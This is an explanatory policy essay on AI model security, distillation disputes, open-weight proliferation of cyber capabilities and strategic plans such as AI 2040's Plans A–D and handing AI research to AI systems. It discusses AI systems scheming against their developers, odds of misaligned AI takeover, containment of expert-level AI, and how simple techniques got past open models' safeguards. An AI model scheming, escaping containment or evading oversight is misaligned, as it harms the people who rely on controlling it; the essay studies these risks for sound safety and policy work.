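An SL5 attacker might have a thousand specialists, a budget of up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge. Nevo and colleagues found that SL5 wasn't yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. According to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt.

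It's hard to know how secure companies are, since they have good reasons not to publish details of their defences. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or getting to SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was a personal estimate.

The companies' documents are clearer about the lower levels than about SL5. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop most criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, but not a state that makes the company a priority target. For models that can automate AI research, it plans only the security projects described earlier and does not promise that they will stop a state.

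Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists security controls for High, the lower of its two danger levels, but doesn't use RAND's scale. At Critical, the upper level, OpenAI has to halt development until it has specified what protection would be enough.

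These documents leave a gap in protecting the most dangerous capabilities. A state would give top priority to stealing a system that can automate AI research, and SL4 isn't meant to stop a top-priority operation. One company can probably reach SL3 by spending more and accepting slower work, but it can't run its own counter-intelligence service.

### Ideas leak, and rivals rediscover them

Securing model weights does less to protect research ideas, because staff who leave remember what they learned, as Bowman pointed out. California law, which covers several American frontier developers, generally voids contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

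A rival may develop a dangerous capability independently, without a leak. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen since it began testing. If two companies reach a similar capability in the same month, perfect secrecy at either one would make little difference.

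It can also be hard to tell afterwards by which route a capability spread. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid most of the model's reasoning and didn't publish the training method. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and a description of how it was trained. DeepSeek may have worked out the method itself, helped by knowing that such a model was possible. American officials believe it also used American models to help develop R1.

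### The dispute over distillation

The officials detailed this charge on 8 September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of having extracted billions of tokens (small pieces of text) through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

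The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where requests came from. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

China rejected the accusations. Embassy spokesperson Liu Chang called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry", according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026). The six companies didn't immediately respond to Shepard's questions. CNN reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and its strength in science and technology, and called for more cooperation with the US.

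The evidence that the companies distilled American models looks fairly strong, though this is often confused with the separate question of how much it helped them. Anthropic had already reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it traced to three Chinese developers. American companies have a commercial interest in making this accusation, but the agencies named particular models and the skills each company wanted.

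How much distillation contributes to these companies' models is much less settled. The agencies call it the core of the six companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, agreed that distillation from Claude had clearly helped that model but thought it fell far short of explaining the model's performance. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model so far, and its preliminary score on one broad index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The AI policy writer Dean Ball also thought distillation alone couldn't explain K3's performance, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*.

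Some of the dates in the advisory are also odd. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in January of that year. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions, but not the original R1, which first convinced many people that China was catching up.

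Developers can make distillation harder without waiting for a government. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that hit their usage limit immediately. A provider can then show less of the model's reasoning, vary its answers, or quietly send the customer to a weaker model. However, an honest customer with unusual habits may also get worse answers without knowing why.

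The agencies also want providers to share what they find, because a campaign spread across several companies can look ordinary to each. Governments can add penalties, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions. But if Mowshowitz and Ball are right, even ending distillation completely would only slow these developers.

### Open weights can't be recalled

A company that offers a model through its own servers can monitor customers, ban them, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it permanently loses these options. AISI points out that users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run them on private machines where nobody can monitor their use.

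Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the clearest case so far of a dangerous capability spreading this way. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, found that the model could build complete software exploits by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in a test on the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

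Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. When AISI tested earlier open models from Z.ai and DeepSeek, it likewise found that their safeguards barely hindered it.

The size of the largest models slows their spread a little. Kimi K3 is about 1.5 terabytes, and a recommended setup for running it uses 64 or more AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. This excludes most hobbyists, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. Smaller models can also be dangerous. Given public information about two known flaws, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced an exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

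### How long the leaders stay ahead

The most recent estimate of how far open-weight models generally lag behind closed ones comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. According to a Japanese summary of his work on HeadTopics (2026), he uses one fixed version of a benchmark index because the usual index changes too often for fair comparisons over time. He takes the date a developer published a model's weights and looks back for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

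By this method, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when it came out. By 3 December 2026 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Most of the open models Raschka examined were two to six months behind on release.

Open models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they do in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used an index that the research group Epoch AI built for cyber capabilities. The leading open model in October, GLM-5.3, had a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January.

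Other methods give broadly similar results. Before GLM-5.3 came out, AISI ran 70 short cyber tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks, and estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The research firm Lyptus estimated 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, estimated 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate.

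The measured lag of open models can depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public data but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may train on public tests, deliberately or not, which makes their models look better than they are. Mowshowitz suspected something similar of Kimi K3 and guessed it was really about six months behind.

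Open models can also catch up faster than average on a particular dangerous capability. On the Chrome exploit test, the open model GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to Mythos Preview, released in April. That gap is about four months, compared with an average of six or seven. Anthropic had expected many other companies to need six to twelve months to build models in Mythos Preview's class, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

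These estimates measure the time between public releases. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead is longer than these estimates. A successful theft of those models would eliminate that lead.

### What a lag of three or six months allows

Suppose a closed model is very good at finding flaws in software, and its developer lets trusted defenders use it first. The table shows how many days remain before anyone can download an equally good model, using Raschka's 93 days and Epoch's cyber estimate of 195 days. The time each step takes is invented.

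| Step | Time needed | Days left with a 93-day lag | Days left with a 195-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders can apply to use the closed model | – | 93 | 195 |
| The developer vets them and gives them access | 14 days | 79 | 181 |
| They find the most serious flaws | 30 days | 49 | 151 |
| Software makers write and publish fixes | 45 days | 4 | 106 |
| Customers install the fixes | 60 days | 56 days too late | 46 |

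The shorter lag leaves enough time to produce fixes but not to install them, while the longer lag leaves enough time for every step, with about six weeks to spare if nothing goes wrong.

Extra safety work on the model uses up the same time. If the developer first spends 120 days on testing and the open developers don't slow down, the 195 days shrink to 75. With a lag of 93 days, the open model comes out 27 days before the developer's own. This is the worst case, because holding back a model also prevents others from distilling it, which could slow them down. A delay would help more if rivals depended heavily on distillation, so the dispute about Kimi K3 matters for judging how useful a delay is.

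Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fell between the table's two columns. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in about four months. But software makers still have to write the fixes and customers have to install them, which are the slowest steps in the table.

### The case for resilience over restriction

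Some researchers think restriction is the wrong main strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for *resilience*, meaning strengthening society so that it can absorb misuse and accidents. They thought non-proliferation would be hard to enforce and would create dangers of its own.

Their argument is partly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and the cost keeps falling. A rule that has to cover five companies today might have to cover hundreds in a few years, including some in countries that never agreed to it. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so enforcing it would require more and more surveillance.

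Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that restriction makes society brittle. A country whose safety depends on nobody else having a capability has little protection once the weights leak. They would put defences closer to where the harm happens. An email filter that catches fraudulent messages works whether a person, a closed model or a stolen one wrote them.

Their objection about power is, I think, the hardest for supporters of restriction to answer.

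If only a few companies may build or offer powerful AI, they face less competition, and everyone else depends on their prices and judgement. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect thousands of products at once, much as computer worms spread through Windows machines in the 2000s. Someone also has to decide who gets access, and an organisation they overlook, such as a hospital, would have to wait. In 2026 Anthropic chose which defenders could use Mythos Preview, and the US government temporarily restricted access to the latest versions through an export control order.

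Openness also has practical benefits. AISI worries about misuse but says open models let organisations keep their data private, adapt a model to their own needs and do safety research that requires the weights. Open models can be much cheaper too. The security company Semgrep used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to find access flaws of a common type for about $0.17 each, roughly an eighth of the cost with frontier models and a price a small charity could afford.

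Others reached a similar conclusion because they think restriction has already failed. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought these capabilities could be confined to well-meaning users, and agreed. He was slightly early, since Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media around the same time that no open model was close to Mythos at building working exploits, and GLM-5.3 did not come out until August.

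Resilience is difficult because fixes have to reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the time between a software maker publishing the code for a security fix and users receiving the update. Anyone who reads the code in that period can work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. A supporter of resilience could fairly reply that updates need to reach users faster, but browsers are among the easiest software to update, and hospitals and power stations will take longer.

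Restriction and resilience don't always conflict. Project Glasswing restricted a model so defenders could prepare, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time. The two sides disagree more over permanent measures, such as a ban on publishing the weights of capable models. Supporters of resilience can accept a head start of a few months but still object to a rule that leaves the same few companies in charge for decades.

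### What each side expects when a capability gets out

Supporters of restriction predict that free access to a dangerous capability will greatly increase the number of people able to cause serious harm, and that the danger will persist because nobody can recall the model. They expect defenders to fall behind wherever fixes are slow or expensive. Supporters of resilience predict more attempts but a much smaller rise in serious harm, because attackers still need money, skill and a way to avoid being caught, while defenders can use the same model and often had a better one first. They expect the damage to fall again as organisations adapt.

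Both views could be partly right. Suppose attackers make 100 serious attempts a year and 5% succeed, giving five successful attacks. If a free model raises the number of attempts to 1,000 and better defences cut the success rate to 1%, the number of successful attacks doubles to ten, even though each attempt is only a fifth as likely to succeed. Defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.5% to get back to five.

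The harm from each successful attack matters even more. A company can usually recover from a cyberattack, and others can learn from it. One release of an engineered pathogen might kill millions of people before anyone had a vaccine, so there may be no chance to adapt. The case for resilience is therefore much stronger for ordinary software than for biological weapons. Someone can reasonably accept open models that are good at finding software flaws and still oppose publishing one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

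The effects of GLM-5.3 will help test both sides' views. If the supporters of resilience are right, software makers should start releasing updates sooner, and any rise in successful attacks should level off as they do. If harm keeps rising among organisations that patch slowly, the supporters of restriction will have the stronger argument, at least for cyberattacks. A few months without a rise in attacks wouldn't settle the question, because criminals also need time to learn to use a new tool. Attackers can also switch to a better open model when one comes out, which these estimates suggest will be soon.

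## What could one careful company do with a lead of months?

If dangerous capabilities spread within months, a careful company without government help has only those months to act. *AI 2040* and Greenblatt's 2025 essay both sort plans by political will, which largely determines how much extra time anyone can get. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the scenario's definitions and estimates.

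| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries agree to a slowdown they can verify, and AI research becomes transparent | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI development to widen its lead, and spends the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
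| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race at nearly full speed, with at least 1% of resources going to safety | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, estimated the time and the chance of avoiding takeover, and he is very unsure of the exact numbers. The last column gives the range across five authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. Plan C lasts only about a month longer than Plan D, so most of its advantage presumably comes from having a leader that takes safety seriously. The scenario also describes a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation helps slow development.

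Greenblatt used the labels slightly differently in 2025. His Plan B was the American government securing one to three years for safety work, and his Plan D was a small team inside a company that had little interest in the problem. His Plan D is a case of the scenario's Plan D, because such a team would probably be at a company that was racing.

### What Plan C assumes

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who led the work on *AI 2040*, describe Plan C in the scenario's alignment roadmap. They call the roadmap a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes. Plan C assumes that a responsible company is ahead and that a rival, American or foreign, would overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stopped. The company's leaders would make large sacrifices to keep control of AI, such as slowing down for several months, but they would lean towards going ahead and would take large risks to win.

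These assumptions are fairly generous, because they require the careful company to be in front and to lead by nearly a year. Such a lead would be remarkable among American developers, who by Amodei's account are rarely more than a few months apart.

### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases. The first, preparation, lasts until AI more than triples the productivity of AI research labour, or can do nearly all the work of a fairly senior research engineer. Greenblatt and Larsen think that AI before this point is too weak to be a major threat to humanity by itself, or to transform safety research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a different measure, but it suggests that this phase may be nearly over.

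In the next phase, the company uses its AI systems to do as much safety work as possible. It also uses them to gain time, which is the part of the plan most directed at the outside world. AI could help governments prevent dangerous systems from spreading, or improve the technology for checking international agreements. Researchers could also demonstrate the dangers to officials, who might then be willing to accept the drawbacks of a delay. The roadmap also includes weapons research, which could give a country a longer lead but would be dangerous in itself.

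Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to tell the public if it catches its AI scheming against it, and to use the evidence to push for Plan A. The company should keep records that outsiders can verify, because a rival or a foreign government might suspect it had staged the incident. Greenblatt and Larsen think it very plausible that even good evidence wouldn't persuade the government to coordinate a slowdown.

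In the third phase, the pause, the company by default stops raising its systems' general capabilities when they reach the lowest level at which they could take over AI research and safety work if they were also trustworthy. It waits until then mainly because a month of pausing produces more safety research when the AI doing it is more capable. In one rough estimate, Greenblatt assumes that if AI multiplies the productivity of labour in AI research by *r*, it multiplies the productivity of safety research by *r*^0.6. A month of safety work is then worth 1.9 ordinary months when *r* is 3 and 5.1 when *r* is 15.

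Waiting to pause has risks that this formula leaves out. The company has to operate increasingly dangerous systems before it pauses, and a thief gains more by stealing them. A company with a large lead could also pause earlier.

Slowing down early would also make sense if Chinese developers depended mainly on leaked American models and methods, since they would then slow down too. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that American companies might then match the speed at which China could progress on its own. But if Chinese developers can make much of their progress alone, an early slowdown would use up some of the lead.

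The last phase begins with the *handoff*, when people let AI systems make most decisions about developing and securing later AI systems. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny explain that the AI systems would also make strategic decisions and deal with outside threats, such as a careless rival. People would keep the power to correct the AI systems and would still decide questions of values, such as how to govern the world in the long run.

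Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect the first systems to be perfect. Like Shah and colleagues, they rely on bootstrapping, though they want each system to make the next one wiser as well as better aligned. They are fairly confident that something like this is possible, but they don't know how good the first systems would have to be. The process could also go wrong if keeping later systems trustworthy took so long that a rival caught up.

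Handing over trust and handing over decisions aren't quite the same. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, compares an AI that makes the decisions to a grand vizier who runs a kingdom for a child king. The king's word is still law, but anyone predicting whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. People could in principle let AI make every important decision and still be able to stop it from seizing power, though Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine.

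A company can also hand control to its AI systems without deciding to. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to keep increasing their systems' capabilities while insisting that people are in charge, until people are too slow to follow what is happening. They think a deliberate handoff would be safer, because the company would at least have tested the systems for the job. One reply to *Types of Handoff to AIs* argues that giving up control could be right even when there is a serious chance the systems are scheming, because the alternatives might be worse. That only makes sense if the company can't get more time, and this lack of time is the main weakness of Plan C.

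### Dividing a six-month lead

The company can't spend its whole lead before the handoff, because the new systems will need some of that time to handle rivals and keep their own successors safe. Redwood Research guesses that systems that start out in good condition would have a better than 90% chance of managing with about a month. But Greenblatt and Stastny don't expect anyone to know the required time very precisely, and they use three months as an example elsewhere in the essay.

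Suppose the leader in the hypothetical race pauses with a six-month lead. More safety work before the handoff makes the systems more likely to be trustworthy, but each extra month helps less than the one before. Suppose the chance that they are trustworthy is 60% after three months of this work, 67% after four and 72% after five. If they are trustworthy, suppose their chance of managing what follows is 50% with no reserve, 90% with one month, 95% with two and 97% with three. Only the 90% is based on Redwood Research's guess, and the other figures are invented.

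| How the company divides the lead | Chance of success if the lead is six months | Chance if it is really five months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months before handoff, 1 after | 65% | 36% |
| 4 months before, 2 after | 64% | 60% |
| 3 months before, 3 after | 58% | 57% |

If the company knows its lead is six months, spending five months before the handoff is slightly better than spending four. If the lead is really five months, the five-month plan leaves no reserve and is much worse. When the two leads are equally likely, the chance of success is 50% if the company plans to keep one month of the six in reserve, 62% if it keeps two and 58% if it keeps three, so it should keep two. A company that isn't sure how far behind its rivals are therefore has a good reason to start the handoff earlier than it would like.

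The months aren't equally productive. With *r* at 15, the four months before the handoff would give the company about 20 ordinary months of safety research. Greenblatt expects safety work to fall further behind when AI becomes more capable than this, because safety work is harder to check and people need time to understand it. After the handoff, AI systems might work more than 30 times as fast as people, so each copy could do the equivalent of five years' work in two months. Greenblatt and Stastny therefore see the months before the handoff as the bottleneck.

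The reserve may also grow. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that progress could slow within a couple of weeks of the handoff, because the AI systems might be better than people at negotiating with rivals and building the technology to verify a deal. A rival might also trust them more than it trusts people. But a company that thinks the danger is exaggerated has little reason to trust its main competitor's AI, even if that AI negotiates well.

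### What happens to the rivals?

A successful handoff makes the leader's systems trustworthy, but the four rivals are still developing theirs. Greenblatt and Larsen describe several ways the world could then avoid a misaligned superintelligence. Which ones are available depends largely on how much extra effort safety takes.

The most attractive option is for rivals to adopt the leader's safety method. As in Karnofsky's hopeful case, a method that was cheap enough and kept working as AI improved would spread to them, so the leader wouldn't have to stay ahead forever or stop anyone else from building AI.

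Redwood Research gives a way to see how little extra research the method must require. It expresses the extra research needed to keep a system trustworthy as a percentage of the research needed to make it that capable, on a fixed set of chips. If a rival has six months of capability research left, an extra 10% for safety would raise this to 6.6 months. An extra 100% would raise it to 12 months, and safety research of ten times the capability research, which Greenblatt and Stastny don't rule out, would raise it to five and a half years. A cautious rival might accept 18 extra days, but hardly any company would accept five extra years while its competitors carried on.

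Greenblatt and Stastny expect the method to eventually require few resources. Safety research depends more on thinking and less on chips than capability research does, and AI makes thinking plentiful. But rivals need the method soon after the handoff, when it may still require a lot of resources. The leader might therefore do more good by using part of its lead to reduce those requirements than by making its own system slightly safer. Once the method requires few resources, sharing it also gives the leader more time, since each rival that adopts it is one less danger to prepare for.

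If the safety method continues to slow development substantially, the leader can try to stay ahead of careless rivals that don't use it. If the method halved the leader's speed, a rival at full speed would erase a two-month lead in four months. The leader would also have to stay ahead as the competition moved from software to robots, factories and new physical technologies. Greenblatt and Larsen think that rivals that refuse to use such a slow method would very probably build AI that escapes their control, so even briefly losing the lead could be disastrous.

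Regulation could remove this disadvantage by making every developer take on the same safety burden. The leader could press for a rule that requires everyone to use its method, or one that bars other companies from building such systems. A shared rule would make a burdensome method usable, but it needs a government willing to enforce it, and Plan C is mostly for a world where governments do little. Barring everyone else would give one company enormous power, and its rivals would have good reason to suspect its motives.

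The remaining possibility in the roadmap is that the leader stops its rivals by force or sabotage. This could start a war and would leave one company or government with extraordinary power.

### Letting a rival overtake

Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C. Under the plan, the company has too little time to become confident that its systems are safe, but goes ahead because it considers its rivals more dangerous. Greenblatt and Larsen also expect a real company to act much less reasonably than the plan recommends.

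Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover in the scenario's Plan C at roughly 70%, according to Hamamoto, while Lifland and Romeo Dean put it at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. The roadmap's two authors are therefore 50 percentage points apart on the plan they wrote together. This makes it hard to say whether a company following Plan C would reduce the danger or add to it.

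Alternatively, the leader could stop improving its systems and let others overtake it, which the roadmap calls *self-immolation*. It could then put all its resources into safety research and pass the results to whichever company ended up handing over to AI. Stopping would also show governments and competitors that the company's fears were serious, since it would be giving up so much.

Greenblatt and Larsen have two doubts about this proposal. A rival might not apply the exported methods successfully, although they admit that a company could use this doubt as a convenient excuse to keep going. They also think it quite unlikely that any company would agree to the proposal, because chief executives push hard to stay ahead. Yet they find it quite plausible that people will look back on stopping as the obviously right choice.

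The five-developer arithmetic suggests that getting rivals to adopt the method reduces risk much more than stopping does. Stopping alone lowers the overall risk only from 19.0% to 18.5%. When two of the four rivals adopt the method, the risk is 10.7% if the leader stops and 11.1% if it keeps building. Stopping is therefore worthwhile mainly if it frees enough researchers, or sends a strong enough signal, to persuade rivals that would otherwise have refused. Anthropic's argument against a lone pause applies here too.

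A company willing to be overtaken would also want to know which rival was overtaking it. Rivals keep their best systems secret, so it may be hard to tell who is ahead or how careful they are. One commenter on a post about Plan D suggested finding ways for a company to prove its lead without revealing anything that would help others catch up. Companies could then make enforceable promises to give way under agreed conditions. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing did not include a way to prove who was ahead.

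### Clymer's fictional company

In *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer worked out what a fictional leading developer called Magma should do if its only goal were to reduce extreme risks from AI. Like the company in the roadmap, Magma begins by improving its AI quickly. Until AI meaningfully speeds up AI research, Magma's safety staff mainly warn people about the risks, prepare to use AI for safety research, and plan very strong security. Magma's work can end in three ways: its AI becomes trustworthy enough to replace its human researchers, the world agrees to a long pause, or Magma lets itself be overtaken.

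Clymer is more specific about what the company does for others. Magma tries to slow the spread of dangerous technology, helps other developers build AI safely, supports regulation and international agreements, and uses its own AI to defend society. Adoption and non-proliferation are therefore separate tasks, and the company can begin both before it has a finished method. Much of this work comes under buying time in the roadmap. Strengthening society's defences against misuse gets less attention because the company expects to hand over to far more capable systems soon.

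Magma, the company in Clymer's plan, has no investors who want it to win. The plan shows what a company would do if it cared only about risk, but it is less useful to a real board deciding how much revenue or influence to give up. The roadmap's company is more realistic because its leaders want to win, which also makes it less likely to stop when the plan calls for it.

### Ten people inside an unwilling company

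Plan D assumes a company that won't spend any of its lead on safety. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines ten employees who are very worried about misaligned AI at a company that sometimes talks about the danger but doesn't take it very seriously. They can start their own projects but have little influence. Their safety measures have to be so convenient that the company finds it easier to let the employees continue than to fire them.

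Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, says the team can gather evidence of the danger to build political will, put safety measures in place, and do alignment research in the hope of making the company's AI safer to hand over to. A measure must use few of the company's resources and must not make anyone else's work harder, or the company will drop it. The team can still use complicated methods if it handles all the complexity itself.

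How the ten should spend their time depends on whether their company is clearly ahead. If several companies are about equally advanced and some are careless, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, because careful companies can do the research that benefits everyone. If their company is clearly ahead, careful companies behind it should perhaps work mainly on methods the leader can import, so that outsiders do most of the research and the ten only have to get it adopted.

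In the hypothetical race, then, the rival that thinks the danger is exaggerated may never decide to adopt the leader's method, but ten of its engineers might still add a simple version without asking for much. If the leader and one rival use the method and the other three companies don't, the overall risk is 15.1%. If small teams cut the risk at each of those three from 5% to 4%, it falls to 12.4%. Making the leader perfectly safe instead would lower it only to 14.7%.

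The team may get less computing power than this requires. Shlegeris sometimes imagined it having 3% of the company's computing power. Greenblatt had argued for raising the figure above 1%, the team's approximate share of the research staff, because other people in the company would find some of its work obviously reasonable. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind thought 0.3% more likely, since a racing company would consider the team's work less useful than other research, but he thought the team could still do useful safety work with that amount. Another commenter pointed out that 3% was probably more than OpenAI's superalignment team ever received.

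Shah's bigger objection was that almost anything useful changes someone else's work. Even getting the necessary information means interrupting busy people. He later conceded that the team might be able to monitor the company's own use of its AI after the fact, especially if the company could learn something else it wanted to know from the same analysis.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* similarly distinguishes between two ways companies choose safety measures. A reasonable company in a hurry weighs how much safety a measure adds against how much usefulness it takes away. At some other companies, the choice depends much more on internal politics, so a very effective measure may be rejected in favor of one that nobody objects to. Researchers who want a careless rival to adopt their work therefore need to know who would have to approve it, as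 well as what it costs to run.

The ten could also lose access to the most important work. The company might keep teams apart, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. It might refuse to let the ten publish evidence that its AI is dangerous, so the public could learn less from people inside the company than from researchers elsewhere. One commenter suggested whistleblowing and anonymous leaks.

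Shlegeris usually advises worried employees against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He has talked to many people who left because they found such companies unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. They may have been right about their research, but someone at the company still has to put the results into practice.

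## What do the plans propose if governments are willing to act?

A careful company can gain months for safety work, but governments that restrain every developer in their countries might gain years. The most detailed plan for this is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) explains that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as the authors expect, including by cheating when it benefits them. The scenario can therefore suggest whether a wise American policy would work, but not whether the United States would choose it. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so he isn't a neutral source on it.

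### A deal that assumes both sides will cheat

In the scenario, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it can't slow its own companies without letting China get ahead. It proposes joint regulation, and China agrees. The authors find this plausible because China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it, and because Chinese leaders have their own worries about disruption and loss of control. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to protect each side even if the other cheats as hard as it can. It has three steps:

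1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them, so the governments can order them to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check.
2. They locate the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest.
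3. They move almost all the chips into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. Monitoring equipment shows each government what the other is running. Alexander expects this equipment to take one to two years to develop.

Inspectors have to establish that known data centres are running only what their owners declared, and that nobody has a large undeclared one. Visits to known sites can't rule out undeclared ones, so the deal requires tracking chips from the factory onwards.

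Frontier development pauses while the governments set this up. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train more capable models under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s the companies stop making models more capable, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these models to work on alignment. The models don't have to be trustworthy at first, because they work inside sealed data centres whose connections are so slow that copying out the weights would take decades. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

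Some readers doubted that anyone could contain millions of expert-level AI systems for years. The AI Futures Project replied that if containment doesn't work at that level, both countries should pause at a lower level where it does. That is a sensible rule, but regulators would have to notice containment failing before it failed badly.

### The chips that nobody finds

Alexander reports the authors' estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. In a more detailed version of the estimate, the authors think a competent Chinese effort that starts a year before the deal could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of cheating.

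These percentages are of the world's chips, not China's. If China owned 15% of the world's chips, for example, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding more than 9% of its own. Alexander's claim that the United States could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips is therefore too optimistic, though the danger depends mainly on how many chips are hidden.

Plan A aims to finish its work before hidden chips can matter, so it doesn't rely on finding them all. In a branch of the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The AI Futures Project compares this with about 200 million for the whole world at the start of 2029. Roughly half of that is for AI research and development, which is about 200 times what the secret project has. The AI Futures Project thinks the secret project would need more than a decade to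 build an AI that gave China a decisive advantage.

They estimate about a 10% chance that, before 2040, such a project secretly builds AI that is better than top experts at almost everything. One of them puts the overall risk of a hidden project overtaking the deal at around 20%. They also expect reliable lie detectors and better monitoring to expose a hidden project by the late 2030s, although they think such lie detectors are only about two-thirds likely to exist by then.

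### What the deal does for adoption and non-proliferation

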